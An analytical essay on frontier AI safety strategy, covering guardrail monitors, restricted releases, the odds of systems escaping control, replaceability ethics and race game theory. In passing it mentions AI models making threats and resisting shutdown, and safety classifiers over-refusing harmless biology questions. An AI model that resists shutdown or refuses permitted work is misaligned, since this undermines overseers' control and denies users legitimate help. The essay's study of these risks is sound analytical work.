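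The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together, and such patterns are rare. The argument for a small *C* is that training never rewards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Both arguments are plausible, but the bound depends on both numbers, and nobody has measured either for a real system. The paper also gives requirements for relabelling the training data but not a finished method. It does not cover catastrophes that follow from a single honest mistake, people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, or agents that somebody builds around one. Leaving out such agents matters a great deal, because the software needed to turn a good predictor into an agent may be fairly simple.

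Building narrow or non-agentic systems mainly reduces the danger of losing control, and does much less to prevent misuse. A protein model, for example, makes no plans and cannot escape, but Maiwald and colleagues warn that someone could use one to help design a new pathogen.

Scientist AI would also be expensive. Bengio told The Guardian that the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors (reported in TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*), so a developer would have to train a second frontier model to monitor the first. LawZero started in June 2025 with about $30 million. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million, which LawZero (2026) says will pay for researchers, a Berlin office and computing power in Canada. That is a large sum for a non-profit but well under 1% of Anthropic's share offering.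 For now, a developer that wanted to adopt the design would have to work from theory, because there is no existing product to copy.

### Restricting who can use a model

A developer can leave the model as it is and limit who can use it. In 2026 Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected users, and OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber features of GPT-6 Astra to a small group. This reduces misuse by outsiders. It may also give defenders a head start, since a model that finds flaws in software can help its owners fix them before attackers have a comparable model. A developer can go further and delay a model altogether, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

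The effect of restricting access is hard to measure, because nobody can count the attacks that wider access would have led to. The drawbacks are clearer, since the developer gives up sales and honest security researchers outside the chosen group go without a useful tool. If the public gets the same underlying model with some features blocked, the protection depends on classifiers and refusals, which jailbreaks sometimes defeat. Removable modules would make the restriction harder to bypass, because the public version would lack the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler variant, in which a filtered model can look up sensitive material in a database that only trusted users may open.

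Limited release doesn't restrict the developer's own use of the model. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, arose from a test rather than a customer's use. Limiting the number of customers also does little to reduce the risk of recursive self-improvement, because the company still has the model, and it leaves fewer outsiders able to study what the model does.

### Harms that add up, and harms that need one unsafe model

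How much these changes help depends on how the harm arises. Suppose each use of any developer's model carries the same risk. One developer supplies 30% of all use and cuts its own risk per use by 80%. Total risk falls by 0.30 × 0.80, or 24%. Now suppose the safer product is less useful, and half of this developer's users move to rivals that have changed nothing. The developer keeps 15% of all use, so total risk falls by only 0.15 × 0.80, or 12%. If the rivals were more dangerous from the start, the gain is smaller still. With half the users leaving, it disappears once the rivals' risk per use is 1.8 times the developer's original risk per use.

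If a developer removes some virology knowledge from its model, the users who leave probably won't be a random sample. Most people who want help with spreadsheets won't notice the change, but someone planning an attack will notice at once. If only 5% of users switch to other models but they include everyone with bad intentions, total misuse does not fall at all.

These calculations work for harms that accumulate with use, such as fraud or routine hacking, but not for a catastrophe that needs only one unsafe model. Someone who wants help with a pathogen will look for the least careful developer. If one rival's model already gives that help, the careful developer's 80% cut barely reduces the total risk.

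Loss of control may be similar, but the size of the risk matters here. Suppose four developers each build one system, and each system has the same independent chance of escaping control. One developer then cuts its system's chance by 80%.

| Each system's chance of escaping | Chance that at least one escapes, before | After one developer's cut | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 20% |
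| 50% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 5% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 99.92% | under 0.1% |

If each system has only a small chance of escaping, those chances nearly add up, so one careful developer can remove about a fifth of the total chance of an escape. But if every system is very likely to escape, at least one of the other three will almost certainly do so, however careful that developer is. So the more dangerous developers think everyone's systems are, the less they can achieve by improving only their own.

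The chances are also probably not independent. Frontier developers train their models in much the same way, so a method that fails at one company may well fail at all of them. One developer's precautions would then do little, even if the risk were small.

A developer in the lead has more influence until others catch up. If only its model can do a certain kind of damage, its decision about that model determines whether people can use AI to do that damage. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. A restricted release could keep a new dangerous capability from most people for about that long. How much good this does depends on what defenders fix in the meantime and on whether rivals would have caught up anyway.

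### Whether an AI can be both useful and safe by design

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any design can be powerful enough to help and still "passively safe", meaning too weak to be dangerous even if its goals are wrong. On their book's website, *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* discusses an AI that only talks, and is used to persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI. To persuade people who are on their guard, it would need to understand in detail how they think and plan around their reactions. They say these abilities are general and would carry over to other tasks, just as an AI trained to drive red cars could also drive blue ones.

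They then consider an AI that only produces mathematical proofs, which a trusted program checks. This looks much safer, but they ask which theorem would stop the next company from building something lethal. If the answer is a worldwide regime that forbids every other kind of AI, then the regime provides the protection and the proof machine adds nothing.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. One is that "helping" means preventing everyone else from building superintelligence, so curing a disease or making one company's products less dangerous does not count. That standard is appropriate if a single unsafe model is enough for catastrophe, but too demanding for harms that add up. Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that a developer cannot confine general abilities to one task, because nobody designs a model's inner workings directly. The experiments with filtering and modules are some evidence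 that developers can separate certain kinds of knowledge, at least in small models, but not evidence that they can separate the ability to plan or persuade.

Bengio and colleagues dispute a third assumption, that a very capable AI will have goals it could serve better by escaping its operators. They accept that a predictor might understand deception thoroughly, but think it would have no reason to deceive. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that training sometimes produces goals nobody intended. The LawZero paper accepts this possibility but argues that such a system would be very rare, so the dispute again depends on the unmeasured numbers in the paper's bound.

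Yudkowsky and Soares say only that they have found no plan that is both narrow and effective, and they suspect that this is no accident. Mechanize, an AI start-up with an obvious commercial interest, complains in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that their book offers no theory that data could refute. The claim about narrow systems is somewhat less open to that complaint, because one good counterexample would refute it. Their argument does little to show that a safer design is worthless, but it gives much better reason to doubt that one would protect the world from other developers.

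### Whether safety work can make things worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, a paper subtitled "a climb to Armageddon?", go further and argue that safety measures may do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not save her in the end. Giving it to her is a mistake, since she would do better to fall now and break a few bones. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

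1. A safety failure will certainly happen. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures mean that AI is likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

People should therefore not provide the safety measures. This resembles the worry about "grey" engine patents, but the conclusion is far more drastic.

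Much depends on the first premise. Suppose a failure today would kill 100,000 people and a failure in ten years would kill 100 million. If failure is certain, a measure that only postpones it leads to far more deaths. But if the measure also cuts the chance of the later failure to below one in a thousand, it is worth having. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can be that reliable, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and near-perfect safety requires precision that causing damage does not. Even if safety usually keeps pace with danger, a brief lapse could be enough for a catastrophe.

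Their doubts rest on simple arithmetic. A constant 1% chance of failure each year makes failure nearly certain in the long run. If that chance instead starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance of ever failing stays below 2%. But the damage a failure would do is also growing. If it doubles each year while the chance halves, every year adds about the same expected harm, and the total keeps rising. Optimism therefore requires believing, as Amodei does, that the chance of failure will keep falling faster than the potential damage grows.

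Another reply accepts that failure is certain but holds that people may learn from an early failure and prevent a worse one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same reasoning applies to each new climb, and that institutions learn slowly. But their definition of failure allows a better version of this reply. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, so it does not count as a failure under their definition, and developers can learn from incidents like it without waiting for 10,000 deaths.

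Another possible answer is to add measures that limit the damage from a failure. The paper compares these to handles fixed to a rock face, and concedes that they might be a good idea because a climber could grab them on the way down as well as on the way up. But it expresses doubt that such measures could cope with the largest disasters, and points out that they may also affect the timing of a failure.

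A reader in a LessWrong discussion of *AI safety* raised a more basic objection, that people like Yudkowsky mainly want a halt. The third premise does not apply to a halt, because a climber who stops at four feet gets no higher. It does not apply to every design change either, since filtering makes a model less capable in the filtered subject and a restricted release puts a powerful model in fewer hands. A guardrail seems much more like the climber's chalk, because a company that trusts its guardrail is likely to deploy stronger agents. Filtering could have the same effect if a developer treated a clean biology test as permission to train a larger model sooner. A developer that takes the argument seriously would have to decide in advance how much more powerful a system each safeguard justifies building.

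## Whether one developer's choice matters if others will build anyway

A developer may know how to build something safer, or be willing to stop, but expect its rivals to do neither. It then has to consider replaceability, the claim that if one developer or employee refuses to do the work, another will do it instead. If that is true, whoever refuses loses a great deal, and no one else seems to benefit.

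Some people inside the companies rest almost their whole case for building on the claim that others will build anyway. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's future, and he does not believe that its medical and economic benefits currently justify anyone developing superintelligence. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else may develop it anyway. He adds that people can easily misuse this reasoning, for example when they mainly want to be part of the action.

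### What staying in the race does to the risk

Suppose the first developer to reach superintelligence settles how things turn out for everyone. A careful developer has a 30% chance of getting there first, and a 10% risk of disaster if it does. Its rivals carry a 20% risk. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to see what the answer depends on. If the careful developer stays in the race, the overall risk is:

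0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 20% = 17%

If the developer leaves, a rival will be first and the risk of disaster will be 20%, three percentage points higher than if the developer stays. If disaster means that everyone dies, staying saves about 240 million lives in expectation, so people who accept these assumptions can feel obliged to build something that frightens them.

However, one more strong competitor may also speed up the race, and rivals in a hurry may cut their testing short. Suppose this lifts the rivals' risk from 20% to 25%:

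0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 25% = 20.5%

In this case, the world would be slightly safer if the careful developer had stayed out. Its presence does more harm than good if it raises its rivals' risk by more than about 4.3 points, to above 24.3%. If the race makes the careful developer hurry too, and everyone's risk rises equally, the threshold falls to three points.

The same method works for a developer that stays but slows down to build more safely, or whose rivals copy its precautions.

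| What the careful developer does | Chance it is first | Its own risk | Rivals' risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 0% | none | 20% | 20% |
| Stays, with no effect on rivals | 30% | 10% | 20% | 17% |
| Stays, and rivals hurry | 30% | 10% | 25% | 20.5% |
| Stays, and rivals copy some precautions | 30% | 10% | 18% | 15.6% |
| Slows down and builds more safely | 15% | 5% | 20% | 17.8% |
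| Slows down, and rivals hurry a little less | 15% | 5% | 19% | 16.9% |

In this example, a developer that halves its own risk but also halves its chance of being first slightly raises the overall risk, unless its rivals ease off enough to lower their own risk by about one percentage point. Small changes in the rivals' behaviour matter because one of them will probably be first.

Nobody has measured how much any developer's presence speeds up the others, which would require knowing how the others would have behaved without it. Carlsmith imagines a world without Anthropic and feels worse about it than about the actual one. But he notes that Anthropic's staff would be doing something else in that world, perhaps something useful, and that the company has attracted so many safety-minded researchers that simply imagining the world without it could mislead. He concludes that Anthropic is probably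 good for the world on balance, but says he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

The calculation also assumes that the careful developer's system replaces a rival's. Suppose instead that the rivals build theirs regardless, with a combined risk of 20%, and the careful developer's system adds an independent risk of 10%. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.80 × 0.90, or 28%, compared with 20% if the careful developer builds nothing. So "someone else will build it" is a reason to build only if building one's own system would prevent the other from being built, or if one's own could protect people from the other. Amodei's case therefore depends on his hope that well-made AI will defend against badly made AI.

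A developer's exit could also matter by delaying superintelligence. A two-year delay would give people two more years of life and researchers two more years to work on alignment, even if it didn't change the eventual risk.

### Whether a careful developer pulls its rivals upward

Anthropic's strategy is a bet that its effect on rivals is good. Amodei says the Race to the Top means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting market pressure spread them, not building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. Many recruits chose Anthropic because of some practice it was known for, and when they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done this, he reports, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

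Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can push others harder to improve, but being ahead "also accelerates the field". In the calculation, taking the lead raises the careful developer's chance of being first but may also raise its rivals' risk. With a 50% chance of being first, it could raise the rivals' risk by ten points before it did more harm than good. Amodei does not estimate either effect, though he says Anthropic's record supports the strategy.

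If a company can set its example from second place, it could keep much of the benefit and cause less of the acceleration, so it matters a lot whether the company has to lead. Amodei says in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. But Anthropic has also said publicly that "you can't do safety from second place", which the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included in a list of complaints about the company. In a reply that thezvi reprinted, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better, but maintained that the strategy is "hugely more effective" at the frontier.

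There is little independent evidence that rivals copy safety practices. Amodei's account of the recruits is first-hand, but he has an obvious interest in it and names neither the practices nor the companies. Companies can also become interested in a practice without adopting it. The best-known practice that rivals may have copied is publishing a written policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. This order fits Amodei's account, but the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so the companies may have been responding to the same pressure. A similar doubt applies to embedded evaluators, independent experts with employee-like access who check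 a developer's safety practice from inside. Anthropic committed to them first, and the White House accord that followed in September recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

Amodei's reply to Calvin contains a counterexample. Anthropic's classifiers block so many harmless questions about biology that biologists joke about them, and months of work have not solved the problem. Competitors that did not copy the classifiers sometimes win customers by advertising their own models as more permissive. These few cases suggest that a practice spreads more easily when recruits admire it and customers don't notice it, while a precaution that makes the product worse gives rivals a selling point. If so, the precautions that lose a company the most business may be the least likely to spread.

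The hiring mechanism has another weakness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they think it wants to hear about, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts good researchers. He still expects the mechanism's effects to be good in most cases.

### The charge that the reasoning only ratchets upward

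Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on safety, and so draws its rivals into both races. That might be worthwhile if the top standard were safe enough, but he considers Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate". The calculation supports his emphasis on the standard. If the careful developer's risk is 18% instead of 10%, staying in the race lowers the overall risk by only 0.6 percentage points, and a rise of less than one point in the rivals' risk cancels that reduction.

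Yudkowsky and Soares believe that no team using anything like modern methods can build superintelligence without a catastrophe. If they are right, a careful developer has no advantage to offer, and any acceleration it causes only does harm. On their book's website, *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* argues that Anthropic benefits from critics who judge it against its rivals, because a company in a normal industry would not earn praise for restraint while endangering billions of lives. Yet the same page supports the premise that rivals would carry on. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing's managers played down a flaw in the 737 MAX before crashes that killed 346 people. Both are still huge companies, so the page concludes that nobody should count on careless developers to fail. Yudkowsky and Soares think a company that feels forced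 to race should be begging world leaders to end the race.

*Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?* disputes the claim that researchers need ever stronger models to learn how to make them safe. It grants that this claim made somewhat more sense in 2015, but argues that developers have since produced enough unexplained behaviour, including threats and resistance to shutdown, to occupy researchers for decades. It tells any executives who really built AI only to study it, "You can stop pushing." A developer could reply that stronger models may fail in new ways that today's models cannot reveal. This is a fair point, but it would justify building the next model however dangerous it was.

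The replaceability argument has the same defect, which is why the Slate writer's phrase "one-way ratchet" is apt. If the rivals' risk were 60% and the careful developer's 50%, staying would still look right because it would lower the overall risk from 60% to 57%. The calculation includes no limit above which the risk is too high. The argument also encourages new companies to join. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, so worry about careless developers has twice added a developer to the race. Each developer may also overrate its own safety relative to the others'. If three developers each believe that their own risk is 10% and the others' is 20%, all three will stay, even though at least two of them must be wrong.

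A developer could escape the ratchet by deciding in advance when it would stop. Amodei says Anthropic believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That condition is very hard to meet, because hardly anyone can prove that a technology could never be safe. It also doesn't cover the situation Hubinger described, in which safe superintelligence may well be possible but nobody has a plan for it.

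Carlsmith goes further than his employer, Anthropic. He thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy, or to alignment research that it gives away, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, described his personal rule in an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay. He would stop if he had an AI that could do unlimited harm and saw concrete signs that it wanted to. If the AI might be able to take over the world, and he could not tell whether it wanted to, he would ask what stopping would achieve. Announcing that Anthropic was stopping because its system was unsafe might persuade governments and rivals to act, or people might laugh and continue the race.

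Leaving can also affect rivals, as Karnofsky's question implies. If a dramatic exit frightened them into cutting their risk from 20% to 16%, leaving would be safer than staying, which carries a 17% risk. Nobody has measured this effect either. Under his rule, however, whether to stop in the uncertain case depends on a political forecast that a company with a lot of money at stake would struggle to make impartially.

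### Glover's weapons scientist

Moral philosophers were arguing about replaceability long before frontier AI. Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, imagined a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover noted that hired killers and torturers could give the same excuse, since somebody can always be found to do their work, but few people would accept it from them.

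Glover nevertheless thought that consequences decide the matter, so an act that really makes no difference is not wrong on that account. But he argued that people are usually mistaken when they say their acts make no difference. One common mistake involves harms that come in degrees. He imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village of 100 people, each taking one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The bandits later develop scruples, so on the next raid each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, and no bandit thinks he has hurt anybody, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm.

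Faster AI development is plausibly a harm of this kind. If 20 similar contributions together bring a dangerous system forward by a year, then on Glover's principle each contributor is responsible for a twentieth of that acceleration, even if that share is hard to see. He treated all-or-nothing outcomes differently. One vote in an election matters only if it changes the result. Whether somebody builds a fatal system is more like an election outcome.

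For the weapons scientist, Glover relied on side effects. If the scientist refuses the job, he may find more useful work, while the person who takes it might not have chosen useful work anyway. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues. He can also campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and plans to do it slowly, he has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Effects on other people can also build on themselves in what Glover called spirals, as when a party that loses votes looks hopeless and loses more.

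But side effects do not always favour refusal. Glover admitted that they may be too weak to justify refusal by an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects, and that a refusal by somebody as famous as Bertrand Russell would matter much more. A frontier developer resembles Russell, since the whole industry would notice if it stopped. Carlsmith also lists good side effects of staying, such as publishing alignment research and demonstrating dangerous behaviour in frontier models. He is wary of relying on any that would cost Anthropic much commercially, which weakens the list because those may matter most.

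Another traditional response is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thought this question either leads back to the original answer or gives dangerous advice. If one describes the act fully, as taking a job that someone equally able would otherwise take, it still changes nothing when everyone does it. If one ignores what others will do, the advice might lead a country facing a nuclear-armed enemy to disarm alone and be destroyed. Carlsmith considers a modern version, that a developer should follow the policy it wants all developers to follow. He replies that some competitors plan to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice gives no reason to expect a similar choice from them. This reply is convincing about those competitors, but much less so about developers who say they would gladly slow down if the others did.

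### Wrongs that others would commit anyway

Other philosophers deny that a person's responsibility depends on the difference he makes. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) discussed two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter changes whether the man dies, yet both clearly act wrongly. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. By this reasoning, if several developers together cause a disaster that would not have happened had they all stopped, none can excuse itself by pointing out that the others would have caused it anyway.

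A careful developer can answer that its case differs from that of these gunmen. Either gunman could have lowered his gun without making things worse for the victim, whereas the developer claims that if it withdrew, the risk of disaster would rise from 17% to 20%. Parfit's argument is strongest when a developer's presence makes no difference, or when the acceleration cancels out the benefit of its care. It is much harder to say that the developer wrongs people by staying if its presence does lower the risk.

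Bernard Williams took up that kind of case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with small children and poor job prospects, is offered work on chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. An older colleague tells him that if he declines, the job will go to a man with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. If only consequences matter, George should clearly accept. Williams objected that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. He thought a theory that requires George to drop his deepest convictions whenever somebody else is about to behave worse undermines his integrity.

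An obvious objection is that George's integrity does nothing for the weapon's victims. If his slower work would save thousands of people, his refusal begins to look like a way of protecting his own conscience at their expense. Williams himself gave some weight to the number of lives at stake. In another of his examples, a captain will shoot 20 villagers unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them. Williams thought that Jim should probably do it, although he denied that the answer is as obvious as utilitarians make it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) compares Jim's case with that of Glover's scientist. Williams's argument about integrity also fits people better than companies. A researcher can have convictions that shape a whole life, but it is doubtful whether a corporation has that sort of integrity.

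Complicity, meaning participation in a wrong that others commit, is a related ground for refusing. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that someone who knowingly joins a collective project shares responsibility for what it does, even if his own part changed nothing. His example was the bombing of Dresden, where any single airman could say that the city would have burned without him. The argument applies quite directly to an employee, who shares in the company's project. It applies less well to rival developers, because they have no common project and each would prefer the others to stop. A careful employee can answer that taking part to restrain a project differs from taking part to advance it, but that depends on the employee's work, since training a more capable model advances the project whatever the motive.

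The remaining argument is that frontier developers expose billions of people to a risk without their consent. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be able to expose everyone alive to such a danger, and he backs efforts to prevent it. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon called the race a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

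If every risk required consent, nobody could drive a car or fly an aeroplane over a town. But those risks are small, most people share in the benefits, and public rules limit the danger, none of which is true of a 10% chance of extinction. A better defence is that the careful developer reduces a risk that would exist anyway. If people had to choose between a 17% risk and a 20% risk, they would choose 17%, so the developer is doing what they would want. But most of them would ask for a third option, in which nobody builds superintelligence until someone knows how to do it safely. A developer can fairly appeal to the choice between 17% and 20% only if it has done what it can to make that third option available. If it lobbied against such limits, it would be helping to create the forced choice it uses to defend itself.

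### Staying, resigning and speaking out

Employees face the same questions on a smaller scale. When a researcher resigns, the company loses only the difference between that person and the next-best candidate. A pretraining researcher's departure may slow the company very slightly, while an alignment researcher's may leave the work to someone less careful. Carlsmith says someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, to a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is already doing. He thinks particular people can still do enough good there to justify joining, and he names Hubinger as one.

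The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its bomb programme, and he left. He was apparently the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds before the bomb was finished. His departure had no visible effect on the work, and the United States tested a bomb the following July. He wrote in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that he had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his example could not influence them. His influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, for which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

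Rotblat treated "the enemy will build it" as a factual claim that could stop being true, and acted when it did. AI researchers cannot say their rivals have given up, but they can check how close those rivals are, which Coxon thinks people exaggerate. He warned against using excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

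When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, at 75, he said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and leaving mainly gave him that freedom. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. Other researchers probably would have developed neural networks eventually, but by calling this an excuse, Hinton suggested that its truth did not entirely settle the matter for him.

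Coxon first decided only that "I can't be part of this anymore", and concluded later that his resignation might be useful, International Business Times reports. Williams would have recognised that order of reasons. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, so the company could presumably replace his labour easily. He also had no scandal to reveal, since he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared that competitive pressure would lead it to do so later.

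If Coxon's resignation made a difference, it was through the side effects Glover described. Glover had written that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Coxon asked other researchers whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or demand different conditions, and several did speak up. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that the more senior people at AI developers are, the more worried they tend to be. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said that Coxon was right. Amodei published his first call to slow frontier AI development four days after the resignation, although nobody has shown that Coxon prompted it. Resignations would affect the companies' ability to build only if they kept prompting more resignations, and there is no sign of that.

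Hubinger shows what an employee can do by staying. Stanciuc reads his reply as an honest statement from someone who finds the reasoning good enough to keep working under. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for superintelligence carried more weight than an outsider's would have, because he leads alignment work at the company concerned. A former employee who said the same would have faced questions about his motives. But the admission also exposed Hubinger to the suspicion of hypocrisy that Glover predicted a weapons scientist would face for campaigning against weapons research.

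Newport argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the danger comes mainly from agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days without supervision. He says Anthropic and OpenAI could drop these agents with essentially no effect on their projected revenue. If he is right, saying that others will build them anyway is a poor excuse, because a rival would have little commercial reason to take over the work. But he gives no figures, and a developer that expects long-running agents to automate its research would see giving them up as a serious loss even if customers never missed them.

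People who stay also have to judge how useful they are, often when they have a lot of money at stake. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, a reader asked why someone who would help shape Claude should hold shares that might lose value if he found the model unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that shares hardly affect his own decisions, and that his colleagues and his secure, prestigious job probably bias him more. Carlsmith accepted the shares for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for himself and his family. He acknowledged the conflict of interest and said he might give up the shares later.

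Before he started, he also negotiated his freedom to speak. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about everything else without permission as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If the job still stopped him from writing as much or as openly as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

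## Why competition makes restraint costly

Carlsmith's case for staying in the race takes rivals' behaviour more or less as given. But each rival is also guessing what Anthropic will do, and may speed up or slow down in response. Game theory studies decisions like this, in which the best choice depends on what others choose. It can help show when companies that would all prefer a slower pace could keep to one on their own, and when each would have a reason to go faster.

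### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, can each race or hold back. The tables below show their payoffs, with A's first. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by informing on the other.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
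| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position. So both race and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back.

The second table differs from the first only in the value of racing alone, which is 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a rushed system is likely to fail and ruin its developer.

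| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Developer A still prefers to race if B races, but now prefers to hold back if B holds back. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are the two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither developer would gain by changing its choice alone.

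The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, convincing A that B will hold back achieves nothing, because A would then race and collect 4. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by fining any developer that races, and any fine above 1 would be enough here. In the stag hunt, A and B each need only assurance that the other will hold back.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, gave a general condition for holding back:

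*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *p* is the chance that the other developer holds back. The payoffs are *a* if both hold back, *b* for holding back alone, *c* for racing alone and *d* if both race. No value of *p* satisfies the condition in the first table, but any value above 50% does in the second.

Askell and colleagues drew five factors from this condition that favour cooperation: more trust (a higher *p*), a better result when both hold back, a smaller loss from holding back alone, a smaller gain from racing alone, and a worse result when both race. A prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt only when *a* exceeds *c*, so either the payoff from joint restraint must rise or the payoff from racing alone must fall. Once the developers are in a stag hunt, all five factors help. For example, if holding back alone is worth 0.5 instead of 0, A needs to be only about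 33% sure that B will hold back, instead of 50%.

Trust can also do harm. If each developer still does best by racing alone but does worst when both race, the game becomes chicken, in which each wants to race only if the other holds back. A developer that trusts its rival to hold back will then race.

Drug companies also profit from being early, but Askell and colleagues think they avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the seller. These pressures are weaker for AI because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. The problem is worse when competitors are nearly level, since doing slightly less safety work may be enough to take the lead.

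Repeated dealings make restraint easier to sustain, because a company that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. The threat reduces the gain from cheating and can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. But if progress is fast enough, one generation of models could settle the race before anyone retaliates, so recursive self-improvement would make restraint harder to sustain when it mattered most. Askell and colleagues also concede that being first may bring little advantage, since latecomers can often copy the leader's research. In that case, companies would have little reason to race. They present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

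The heads of the frontier developers talk as though they were in a stag hunt, where each player prefers to cooperate if the others will. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed. However, a player in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, because he gains if his rivals believe him and stop. Amodei added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", which suggests he doubts that assurance would be enough.

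### How a narrow lead reduces safety

Developers can also cut their precautions a little at a time, which the two tables don't allow for. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

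A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability. Call the leader's safety level *s*, its lead in capability over the second team Δ, and enmity *e*. To overtake the leader, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then also about *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets *s* × (1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value it puts on a rival's success. It will therefore overtake if

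*s* − Δ > *s* × (1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > Δ / *e*.

The leader can keep its lead with a safety level of up to Δ / *e*, capped at 1. If it takes more care than that, the second team will overtake it by taking less.

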